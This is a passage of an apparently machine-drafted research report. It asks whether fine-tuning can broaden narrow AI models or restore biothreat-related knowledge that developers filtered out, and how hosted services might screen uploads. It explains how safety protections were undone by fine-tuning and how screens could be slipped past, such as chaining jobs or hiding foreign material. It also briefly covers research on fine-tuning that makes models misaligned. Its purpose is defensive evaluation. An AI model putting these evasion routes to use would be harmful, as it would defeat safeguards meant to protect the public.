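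Talkie could do very little with code before it was trained on any. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models several Python functions in the prompt and gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The correct answers were all one-line programs or small edits of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

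*talkie-1930-coder*, published by ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports what a model gained from fine-tuning on 100,000 transcripts of an AI model repairing software by reading files, running commands and editing code. The test was a 446-task version of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real faults in Python projects.

| Model | Tasks solved in each run (of 446) | Average | Spread between runs |
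|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, fine-tuned | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | ±0.69 points |
| Web-trained twin, fine-tuned | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | ±1.04 points |

The spread is the standard deviation between runs of the same trained model. The twin's run counts come from its model card, *talkie-web-coder*. The averages differ by fewer than six tasks, and talkie's two best runs scored the same as two of the twin's three runs. With so few runs, the gap could be chance. The spread also excludes any variation from repeating the training.

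Both scores are very low, and two models near the bottom of a scale can look alike for many reasons, so we can't conclude that training on the modern web barely helps a model learn software repair. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, fine-tuned two modern models from the Qwen 3 family on 400,000 transcripts of the same type. The model with 1.7 billion weights reached 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and the one with 4 billion rose from 4.0% to 26.8%. After fine-tuning, talkie scored about the same as the 4-billion-weight model did before fine-tuning, even though talkie is about three times as large.

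Olmedo's runs used four times as many transcripts, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the starting models. The twin had only as much pretraining as talkie. That is little by current standards, so the twin is a weak example of what web training can do.

The result still matters for narrow models because a model that could barely alter a one-line program learned, through fine-tuning on ordinary technical data, to fix about 20 of the 446 real faults in each run of the test. Olmedo's 400,000 transcripts came to about 5.5 billion tokens, so 100,000 of similar length would be about 1.4 billion. That is about 14,000 times the amount of PubMed text in the medical experiment, and the model was still poor at fixing faults.

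### Starting from random weights

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, come close to measuring how much data it would take to broaden a narrow model if its earlier training were no help at all. They took the architecture of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, reset all the weights to random values and trained only on worked problems. They trained one set of models on 3.2 million mathematics questions with solutions and another on 2.6 million programming questions. Each run covered about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats.

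They gave the same training to the normal Qwen models, which had already seen 18 trillion tokens of general data. These are the results for the versions with 14 billion weights, in percent of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Starting weights | Trained on | School mathematics (MATH-500) | Contest mathematics | Programming (LiveCodeBench V5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Mathematics | 79.2 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
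| Random | Programming | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.0 |
| Pretrained | Mathematics | 92.5 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained | Programming | 0.1 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Pretrained | Neither | 13.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

A model with no earlier training solved half of a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 60% for a model trained on a large part of the web. So a narrow model can become good at a new field with enough of the right data, even if its original training doesn't help. The makers of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the test questions, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

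For the models with random weights, the zeros surely show that skill in one field doesn't spill over into another, since the mathematics models had hardly seen a program. That doesn't explain why the pretrained models also score zero in the other field, because they must have had some knowledge of it. The original Qwen model solved 5.8% of the programming problems, but it solved none after training on mathematics.

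The answer format is a likely cause of the near-zero score. The test accepts a program only inside a marked code block and a mathematical answer only inside a box. When Hassid and colleagues instead searched the untouched model's whole output for an answer, its MATH-500 score rose from 13.6% to 56.5%. A model trained on one format may keep using it when the question calls for another, and so score near zero despite having some ability.

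In another version, Hassid and colleagues first trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on the worked problems. For most model sizes and subjects, this closed between a quarter and 84% of the gap between the model trained from random weights and the fully pretrained one. At 7 billion weights, the programming score on a later version of the same test was 42.9% from random weights, 50.2% with the web text first and 56.0% with full pretraining. The researchers suspect that the web text supplied basic language and a better starting point for learning, not facts about programming. The smallest model did worse with the web text than without it, and so did the second-smallest on one of the two programming tests.

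Mathematics and programming suit this sort of training, as Hassid and colleagues acknowledge, because they depend less on knowledge of the world than most subjects. Three million worked problems might teach a blank model algebra, but not the geography of Africa. Stronger models also wrote the solutions and spelled out the reasoning, so a customer who uploaded ordinary textbooks would have less efficient material.

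### Music, proteins and random numbers before language

A protein or DNA model is not quite a blank model, since it has already learned to predict sequences. Veitsman and colleagues tested whether this kind of training helps a model learn language. The starting materials included protein sequences, piano music, artificial grammars and cellular automata, and some models started on random numbers as a control. All the models then trained on the same mix of English, Dutch and Chinese. The experiment found lower loss but no consistent gain in linguistic ability.

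Music and the grammars saved the most tokens. The best starts matched the final language loss of a model that started untrained, using about 60% of its token budget. Proteins gave a modest improvement, similar to that from random numbers. Ordinary English Wikipedia text beat all of them by a wide margin, even though English was only one of the three languages in the test.

Starting from non-language data changed the average score on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge by about one percentage point at most. This fits the medical result, where the loss also improved but the answers did not.

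The comparison with random numbers suggests that a protein model's training does not carry over well to English. But the models compared were small, and training on proteins changed their weights very little, which suggests that they had not learned much about proteins. A specialist model with billions of weights and a long training run may have more to carry over, but no one seems to have measured this.

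### What sets the cost

The most obvious factor is how far apart the domains are. The filtered medical models had already learned English, biology and chemistry, and only had to learn material that builds on them. Talkie had learned English but nothing about software. A DNA model would have to start by learning how words are spelled. Hernandez and colleagues stress that distance also depends on direction. A model trained on the whole web may learn protein sequences more easily than a protein model learns web text.

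According to the 2021 law, larger models should need less new data for the same result. Later experiments don't show whether this holds for broadening. In the medical tests, the page-filtered models recovered too quickly at every size to show a trend. Only the suppressed models needed clearly more tokens at larger sizes.

The input format can increase the number of tokens needed. If a customer encoded English as DNA for a model such as GENERator, using four nucleotides per character, each token would carry only one and a half characters, compared with about four in an ordinary language model. The same textbook would take more than two and a half times as many tokens, and the model would have to learn the encoding before it could learn any words.

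The amount of data needed depends at least as much on the level of skill as on the other factors. After training on 100,000 tokens, models could sound like a medical journal but were no better at answering medical questions. Learning to repair software, even poorly, took perhaps a billion tokens, and achieving strong results in programming contests took up to 100 billion.

A protein model might need tens of billions of tokens of educational text to pass a school exam in several subjects. This rough estimate, which has a wide margin of error, assumes that the model's earlier training contributes almost nothing, so it needs about as much data as a small language model trained from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion weights were too weak for medical exams to be informative, even with all the medical text left in the training data. At the usual 20 tokens per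 weight, a model of 1.8 billion weights trains on about 36 billion tokens. Well-chosen exercises could reduce the amount needed, as could starting with a narrow model whose skills carry over better than Veitsman and colleagues found.

### Would the data fit through a fine-tuning service?

Microsoft's Azure caps each training file at 512 MB. English text takes about four bytes per token, so one file holds roughly 128 million tokens, less whatever the required formatting uses up. The experiments convert as follows:

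| Training | Tokens | Approximate size | Azure files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prose, pages removed | 0.10 million | 0.4 MB | 1 |
| Medical prose, also suppressed | 2.09 million | 8 MB | 1 |
| Software repair for talkie (estimate) | 1.4 billion | 5.6 GB | 11 |
| General exams from a useless start (estimate) | 36 billion | 144 GB | about 280 |
| Contest mathematics or programming from random weights | 100 billion | 400 GB | about 780 |

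The medical rows fit easily into a single upload. A file-size limit low enough to stop them would have to reject half-megabyte files, and few customers would use such a service. The cap begins to matter at around a billion tokens, but even then a customer could get around it by running 11 jobs in a row, each starting from the model the previous job produced. Several hundred jobs would be slow and expensive, and a provider that monitored its accounts would probably notice them.

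The bottom row overstates how much a customer must upload, because the 100 billion tokens include repeats. A service can also train on the same file several times, which reduces the upload needed. The file size cap is tighter for a DNA model, because writing each character as four nucleotides makes the file four times as large. A 512 MB file would hold only 128 MB of English.

These numbers also may not carry straight over to a hosted service. Hassid and colleagues trained every weight in the model, as did Glarou and Jaggi, but Azure uses LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters. LoRA is more than enough for changing a model's style, but it may not be enough to teach a whole new field, and none of these experiments tested that.

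No study found so far has trained a deployed scientific specialist, such as a protein or DNA model, to general competence through a hosted service. The medical models and talkie were language models from the start, and the models with random weights had no specialty. A direct test would be to fine-tune an open DNA model on English written as nucleotides and give it a school exam after every billion tokens.

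## Can harmless data restore hazardous knowledge left out of training?

In the experiments published so far, harmless data restored some of the missing knowledge when it came from a neighboring subject and none when it came from a distant one. A developer who worries about weapons cares less about a model's general breadth than about its knowledge of the excluded domain, the field whose data the developer removed before the model's first training. A model could learn a great deal from permitted data, which is whatever the developer's exclusion rule lets through, and still know nothing useful about the excluded domain.

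### Why developers leave data out

The genome model Evo 2 is a well-documented case. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. They were releasing the model's weights publicly and didn't want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

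They then checked that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. But they warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with public weights, similarly removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus benchmarks.

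Developers of language models filter text for the same reason. Rathi and Radford note that most leading labs do at least some basic filtering. Training on everything and suppressing the dangerous parts afterwards is less reliable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites research in which suppressed information came back after harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

Anthropic has published an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over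 guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss. The absolute drop in hazardous-knowledge scores is small because the unfiltered model did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to find out how much of the reduction fine-tuning could undo.

One of the researchers' classifiers was the best of six at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless, but adding it as a second check on the real training data made the filtering worse, and the model's hazard score rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A fine-tuning service that tested its upload screen only on artificial examples could have the same problem.

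### Encyclopedia articles and a filtered language model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with ordinary text. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and the others on data without the text they had filtered out about biology with possible weapons uses. The stricter filter removed about 8% of documents, those that contained several terms from a list of keywords.

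O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on "biothreat-proxy knowledge", facts related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. The questions came from a public multiple-choice test on which always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each possible answer separately, without the others shown. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

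They then fine-tuned the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models' scores on the biothreat-proxy questions did not change.

Fine-tuning on the same articles did, however, quickly undo the protection in models that had learned the material and then gone through circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. The articles almost certainly didn't teach those models the answers, because the filtered models were trained on the same articles and learned none. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, and fine-tuning exposed it. For a fine-tuning service, it therefore matters a lot whether a developer left the knowledge out or only suppressed it.

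Text on the excluded subject is more of a threat, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, more than ten times what earlier protections could withstand. Later researchers cite the same figure as the amount needed for recovery. Models recovered much sooner in experiments that used medicine as a harmless test domain, but those experiments measured how well a model predicts journal prose.

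The 305 million tokens would fit in three of Azure's training files, so a limit on file size would not stop the upload. A content screen could in principle, because all of the text is about the excluded subject. The filter that the developer used to clean the pretraining data would be suitable. Good text on the subject may also be hard to get. The makers of the public test reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing.

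These models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, which this experiment could not show. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that other kinds of tampering might elicit more hazardous knowledge from the models they tested.

### A model can use facts it never learned

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using it, so the two protections complement each other. But no combination the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt.

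Harmless fine-tuning data could still help a narrow model work with hazardous subjects. A language model trained on filtered data can use an abstract pasted into its prompt because it handles English well. A protein model fine-tuned on school textbooks might gain the same ability, and a user could then paste in the hazardous facts that the textbooks left out. Neither the fine-tuning file nor the model itself would contain dangerous knowledge.

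O'Brien and colleagues point out that a wrongdoer who can search for the information can usually use it without the model. This argument is strong when the passage simply states the fact, but weaker when the material is long or technical and the user needs help to understand it.

### Measurements from other proteins

The evidence from biology models is less reassuring. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on all available protein sequences and others on data without viral proteins. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, and in total it removed about 5% of all sequences.

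One of their tests was to predict the effects of mutations. In the laboratory, researchers make many variants of a protein, each with a small change, and measure how well each variant works or how stable it is. The model ranks the same variants by how plausible it finds them. The Spearman correlation then compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of variants and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of variant i. This form assumes no ties. A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

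Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the larger models' scores on viral proteins and left their scores on other proteins almost unchanged. But the filtered models still learned something that applied to viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, their average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.071, compared with 0.196 for the unfiltered models. The remaining data alone therefore gave about 36% of the improvement, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%).

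Maiwald and colleagues then took the 3-billion-weight model with the strictest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. They trained a small set of added weights, much as Azure does. The data contained nothing that a harm classifier should flag. On viral proteins, the model's average correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model scored about 0.257 before any fine-tuning, so the harmless data closed 63% of the gap. On a second set of viral tests, unrelated to any of the fine-tuning data, it closed 33%.

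These percentages compare the fine-tuned filtered model with an unfiltered model that had no fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, from about 0.257 to 0.305. Its gain was smaller than the filtered model's (0.048 against 0.073), but its final score was still well above the filtered model's. The unfiltered model had already been trained on viral proteins, so most of its gain probably came from getting better at ranking mutations in general, and much of the filtered model's gain probably did too.

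| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before fine-tuning | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Share closed, against the unfiltered model before fine-tuning | 63% | 33% |
| Gap after both models had the same fine-tuning | 0.091 | 0.123 |
| Share closed, against the equally fine-tuned model | 22% | 20% |

The last row, calculated from the reported gaps, suggests that harmless measurements restored only about a fifth of the performance lost to filtering, with nearly the same result on both test sets. The higher percentages still matter to a developer who promised that the model would be bad at viral proteins, because a user benefits from a better model whatever caused the improvement.

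Adding some viral measurements to the fine-tuning data raised the first score only a little further, to 0.236. Training on the withheld viral sequences themselves restored almost all of the lost performance at every size, and the computing cost less than $80 in the most expensive case.

The numbers are not very precise. The first test set has 18 sets of viral measurements, and the second has 16 that fall into only five groups of related proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also pretrained just one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

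### Why these scores do not measure danger

All of these correlations are low. If the model's scores and the measurements both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.141 means that the filtered model picks the variant with the higher measurement from a pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After fine-tuning it would be right about 57% of the time, and the unfiltered model started at about 59%. Closing 63% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is therefore only a slight improvement to a poor predictor.

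Even a high score would not show that a model was dangerous. In the test, a model ranks variants that a laboratory has already made, by one measured property at a time. Causing harm would take many other abilities that the test doesn't measure. Maiwald and colleagues call their metrics proxies and say that no benchmark yet converts such scores into biological risk. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* are similarly limited, since they test knowledge of facts and not the practical skill to use them.

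A low score does not prove that a model is safe either. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, point out that someone with bad intentions can tolerate many failures. A model that is usually wrong might still occasionally help such a person, and an average score would not show this.

### What a filtered model may already contain

A model's outputs can also understate what it has learned. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced BioRiskEval, which tests what genome models can predict about viruses. In its tests, the outputs of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had an average correlation of 0.034, almost zero, with measured mutation effects in human viruses.

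They then used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the measurement from the numbers inside Evo 2 as it processes a sequence. The probe reached 0.159 without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, comparable to a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses from its training data. Evo 2's internal representations therefore contained useful information that did not show in its outputs.

However, Wei and colleagues had to fit the probe to some viral measurements from the excluded domain, though they used less than 4% of the total. They ran the same procedure on a general language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's score of 0.159 was 53% higher than that model's score of about 0.10. Much of Evo 2's score may therefore come from fitting the probe to the viral sample, and only the rest clearly depends on Evo 2's training on genomes.

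The result still helps explain the protein experiment. Viruses use the same genetic code and the same protein building blocks as other organisms, so a model that learns general biology also learns something about viruses. Harmless fine-tuning might teach the model to use that knowledge better, even if the fine-tuning data includes nothing viral. Nobody has shown directly that this happened in the protein model. Wei and colleagues also stress that the correlations are modest and that their findings do not show a real-world threat.

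### The nearer the data, the more it restores

Wei and colleagues also found that what Evo 2 learned from fine-tuning on some viruses transferred strongly to their close relatives and weakly to distant ones. In *ViroBench*, Dong (2026) reports that DNA models similarly did worse on viruses that were evolutionarily distant from those they had trained on. Variety in the training data mattered more than model size.

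Black and colleagues tested permitted data that was less similar to the excluded data. As a control in a study of Evo 2, they fine-tuned the model on genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which Evo 2's developers had allowed in training. They then measured the model's perplexity on excluded viral genomes. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so a model that guesses evenly among DNA's four letters scores 4. The control's median perplexity fell only from 3.83 to 3.73, and even that drop may have come from repairing damage caused by an earlier change the team had made to the model. On a separate test of predicting the effects of mutations, the control still performed at chance.

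Fine-tuning on excluded viruses lowered perplexity on other excluded viruses to 3.55 and raised the score on the second test modestly above chance. Perplexity did not differ statistically significantly from the control, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the closer data worked better.

The experiments support the rule that permitted data restores more when it is closer to the excluded domain. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore biothreat knowledge to a language model that lacked it, while training on measurements from non-viral proteins recovered part of a protein model's ability on viral ones. The studies used different models and tests, so the rule gives only a rough ordering and can't be used to predict how much a particular file would restore.

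Nearness depends on the skill as well as the subject. The measurements of human proteins helped more in their experiment than the bacteriophage genomes did in theirs, even though bacteriophages are viruses. The measurements gave the protein model direct practice at the task in the test. Evo 2 had already seen many bacteriophages in pretraining, so a few more may have taught it little. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering hurt predictions of how well viral proteins function more than predictions of how stable they are. This may be because stability depends more on physics that all proteins share, but the two kinds of prediction also used different sets of measurements, which could account for some of the difference.

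Some of the apparent recovery near an excluded domain may be better test-taking. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite biothreat-related papers to make them false, hoping that wrong information would strengthen the protection. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these papers often raised their scores instead. Since false papers should not teach correct answers, the team suspects the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

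A developer can also apply the rule before pretraining by excluding subjects closely related to the hazardous one. In models with 650 million weights, Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter for human-infecting viruses with one for all viruses and their close protein relatives. The wider filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much, while barely raising it on other proteins. Yet the model that improved after fine-tuning on non-viral measurements had been pretrained on data screened with this wider filter. To prevent that improvement, a fine-tuning service would have had to refuse ordinary laboratory data on proteins unrelated to viruses, which is the kind of data that customers of a protein model are most likely to upload.

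## What would screening have to detect instead?

A screen would have to detect that a file is likely to give a particular model useful skill in a field where it had none. A harm score can't do this because it doesn't account for the model. Four other signals come closer: whether the items belong to the field the model is meant for, how many subjects the file covers, what the training is predicted to do, and how much training the customer has ordered. No study found so far has tested any of these signals on a narrow model that somebody was trying to broaden. The evidence comes from related problems, such as filtering pretraining data and predicting bad behavior.

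### Does each item belong to the declared domain?

The declared domain is the field of use that a provider or customer states for a narrow model. A service can check a file against it with a domain classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an item belongs to a given field. To build one for a protein model, the service would collect protein data and a wide sample of other material, then train the classifier to tell them apart. The service could then refuse any file in which too many items scored low.

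Rathi and Radford built such a classifier for medicine. They gathered 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages, and had Claude Sonnet 4 label each one as medical or not. They also trained a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear probe to the two models. They scored the result with a measure called F1:

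F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged items that are medical, and R is recall, the share of medical items that are flagged. The document classifier scored 0.94 on its test set. Classifying single tokens was harder. A pair of models with 122 million weights in total scored 0.88 on that task, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million. A company that hosts one specialist model could afford to run a classifier of this size.

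An F1 of 0.94 is good for sorting documents but too low for finding a small amount of foreign material in a large file. The filtered medical models needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up on journal prose, which is less than 0.1% of a full Azure file of 128 million tokens. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of the legitimate tokens as foreign, those mistakes would outnumber the real foreign tokens by about 13 to one.

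A domain classifier also measures only subject matter. Rathi and Radford point out that some data can improve a skill without containing any knowledge of the subject, and a classifier trained to recognize that knowledge would miss such data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not make models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. A classifier based only on topic would have given both datasets the same label.

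In practice, domain filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, as happened with talkie, a language model trained on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues tried to remove later text with a classifier that checked each document for anachronistic word sequences. But when asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws, with some of the dates wrong. It also had information about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

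Levine and colleagues describe two ways modern text can get through. A recent document may have the wrong date in its records, or an old book may have a later introduction or footnotes. A protein file could have similar problems, such as a mislabeled entry or a paragraph of English commentary attached to a sequence. Levine and colleagues also found that AI transcription tools tend to insert modern facts into old texts, so a customer's own software could add foreign material by accident.

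Talkie's training set was about 2,000 times the size of a full Azure file, so the same leak rate would let far less text through in a fine-tuning job. However, a customer may be trying to get material past the filter, which nobody was doing with talkie. Content can also take forms that a domain classifier does not recognize.

### What does the model's own loss add?

A service can also measure scope by calculating the model's loss on each item before training. A model should predict an item badly if it has never trained on anything similar. Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The average loss was higher for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. These are averages over decades, so they don't show that the loss can identify a single modern item.

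An item may have high loss because it comes from a new domain or because it is noise. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, transcription errors turned much of the text into stray symbols. Talkie would presumably predict that text badly, although the book is well within the period its training data covers.

An item can also have high loss because it is valuable specialist data. Suppose a customer has spent years sequencing a family of proteins that nobody had studied. The protein model predicts them poorly, which is why the customer wants to fine-tune it. A screen that rejected every high-loss file would exclude the customers who would benefit most from fine-tuning.

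Subtracting the loss of a broad text model helps with some of these cases. Engineers have long used such differences to choose training data. The numbers below are hypothetical and are in bits per character.

| Item | Protein model's loss | Broad text model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page of contract law | 4.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Page of random letters | 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Newly discovered protein family | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
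| English notes on known proteins | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

The difference is large for contract law and near zero for both the random letters and the new proteins. But it is about as large for English notes about proteins as for contract law, because most of it comes from the language. A protein company would consider those notes ordinary business data.

A narrow model's internal activations may provide another clue. Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe on their filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as one on the unfiltered model. They suspect it was separating unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. The filtered models did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A similar test on a protein model might show that an item was unfamiliar but not what field it came from.

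### How many subjects does the file cover?

A service could measure the spread of a file by sorting its items into topic clusters and calculating the entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of the file's tokens in cluster k. H is zero if all the tokens are in one cluster, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more clusters. 2^H is easier to interpret, since it is the number of equally large clusters that would produce the same entropy.

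| File | H (bits) | 2^H |
|---|---|---|
| 90% protein chemistry, 10% laboratory methods | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Ten school subjects in equal parts | 3.32 | 10.0 |
| Contract law only | 0 | 1.0 |
| 96% protein chemistry, 0.5% each of eight school subjects | 0.36 | 1.3 |

Entropy easily catches the file of ten school subjects. It misses the contract law file, although that file may teach a protein model a new field. It also scores the last file lower than the first, despite its eight extra subjects. If the last file were a full Azure upload, each of those subjects would have 640,000 tokens, more than six times what the filtered medical model needed to catch up on journal prose.

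The result also depends on how finely the service divides the topics. If it split proteins into 50 families of equal size, a file containing only proteins would score 5.6 bits, well above the score for the file covering ten school subjects. The service would therefore have to fix its clusters in advance and treat the declared domain as one of them.

Counting the subjects outside the declared domain that exceed some number of tokens would probably work better than entropy. With a limit of 500,000 tokens per subject, this count would flag both the contract law file and the last file in the table, if both were full uploads. But the limit is hard to choose because the amount of data needed for useful skill varies so much between subjects. Nobody seems to have tested either measure as a warning of broadening.

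### Can gradients predict what the model will learn?

Forecasting the effect of training is closer to what a screen needs, because it uses the model as well as the file. Training data attribution, the study of which data cause which behavior, provides some of the tools. The basic tool is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would change the loss.

Suppose one training step on an item x changes the weights from w to w − η∇ℓ(x; w), where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on x. For a small step, the loss on a set of test questions T changes by about:

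ΔL_T ≈ −η ∇L_T(w) · ∇ℓ(x; w)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on x should lower the loss on the test questions. A service could keep a set of questions for each of 50 subjects and, for each set, add up the predicted changes in loss over the whole file. A large predicted drop in the loss on contract law questions would be a warning. Influence functions refine this method by also correcting for the curvature of the loss.

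However, gradients seem to respond more to the form of an answer than to its subject. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients in eight language models, using questions from five benchmarks, including general trivia, school science and mathematics, with each set written in seven answer formats. Two sets on different subjects in the same format had a gradient similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. The same questions in two very different formats, such as true-or-false and multiple choice, had a similarity of about zero.

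Kim and colleagues also examined LESS, a method that uses gradients to select training data for a chosen task. When the target was a multiple-choice exam, examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in LESS's selection as in the available data. A screen built the same way might flag a harmless multiple-choice quiz about proteins and pass a contract law textbook written in prose. The experiment covered only English questions and general language models, so gradients in a protein model could behave differently.

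Gradient forecasts of broadening may also be unreliable because the formula holds for small steps, and learning a new field takes many steps that change the model a lot. A protein model would probably begin by learning spelling and common phrases, so a law textbook and a cookery book could produce much the same forecast.

Researchers also disagree about how well attribution works in general. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two kinds of test that give conflicting results. One checks whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data, and the other whether it can find examples known to support an answer. Attribution is also less accurate on repetitive data, which matters for broadening because a large textbook collection states the same facts many times and no single page may have much effect.

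*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for misalignment. Influence scores identified data that raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers after training. But the most influential examples differed between models, so a service would have to repeat the calculation for each model it hosts. The scores also can't show how examples interact, and a model may need many different examples before it learns a subject.

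### Can internal activations predict it?

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside itself as it processes an input. Earlier work on "persona vectors" found directions among these numbers that correspond to character traits, such as being evil or sycophantic. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how to use such a direction, v, to score a training example before any fine-tuning:

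score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would give on its own. The function a gives the activations at one layer of the model. A high score means the training answer is further along the trait's direction than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on datasets that were half benign and half misaligned. They scored the examples, removed some, retrained the model and measured its character again. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. The method worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. It was less reliable than influence functions when the data and the questions were very different, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model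 evil.

This method predicts a model's character and may be hard to adapt to capabilities the model lacks. Researchers can find a direction for evil by comparing a model's activations when it gives evil answers with its activations when it gives ordinary ones. To find a direction for contract law in the same way, the service would need examples of the model using its knowledge of contract law, which a protein model could not provide.

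Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a method that doesn't need a direction for the trait. They averaged the model's activations over the training file, multiplied the average by a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model answered test questions. In one experiment, the files looked unrelated to the preference they would create, and neither a keyword search nor a GPT-4o check detected any risk in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a general language model, named each subject when asked about its favorites.

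| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but far too low, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, which a service could not do without already knowing the answer. In a test of the Reagan forecast with 32 training examples, raising the strength from 2 to 3 cut the predicted rate from 21.4% to 3.2%.

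### Forecasting misbehavior with an AI reader

A service could instead have a strong language model read the file and predict the result. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehavior. They scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehavior increased than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models predicting their own behavior did worse than chance.

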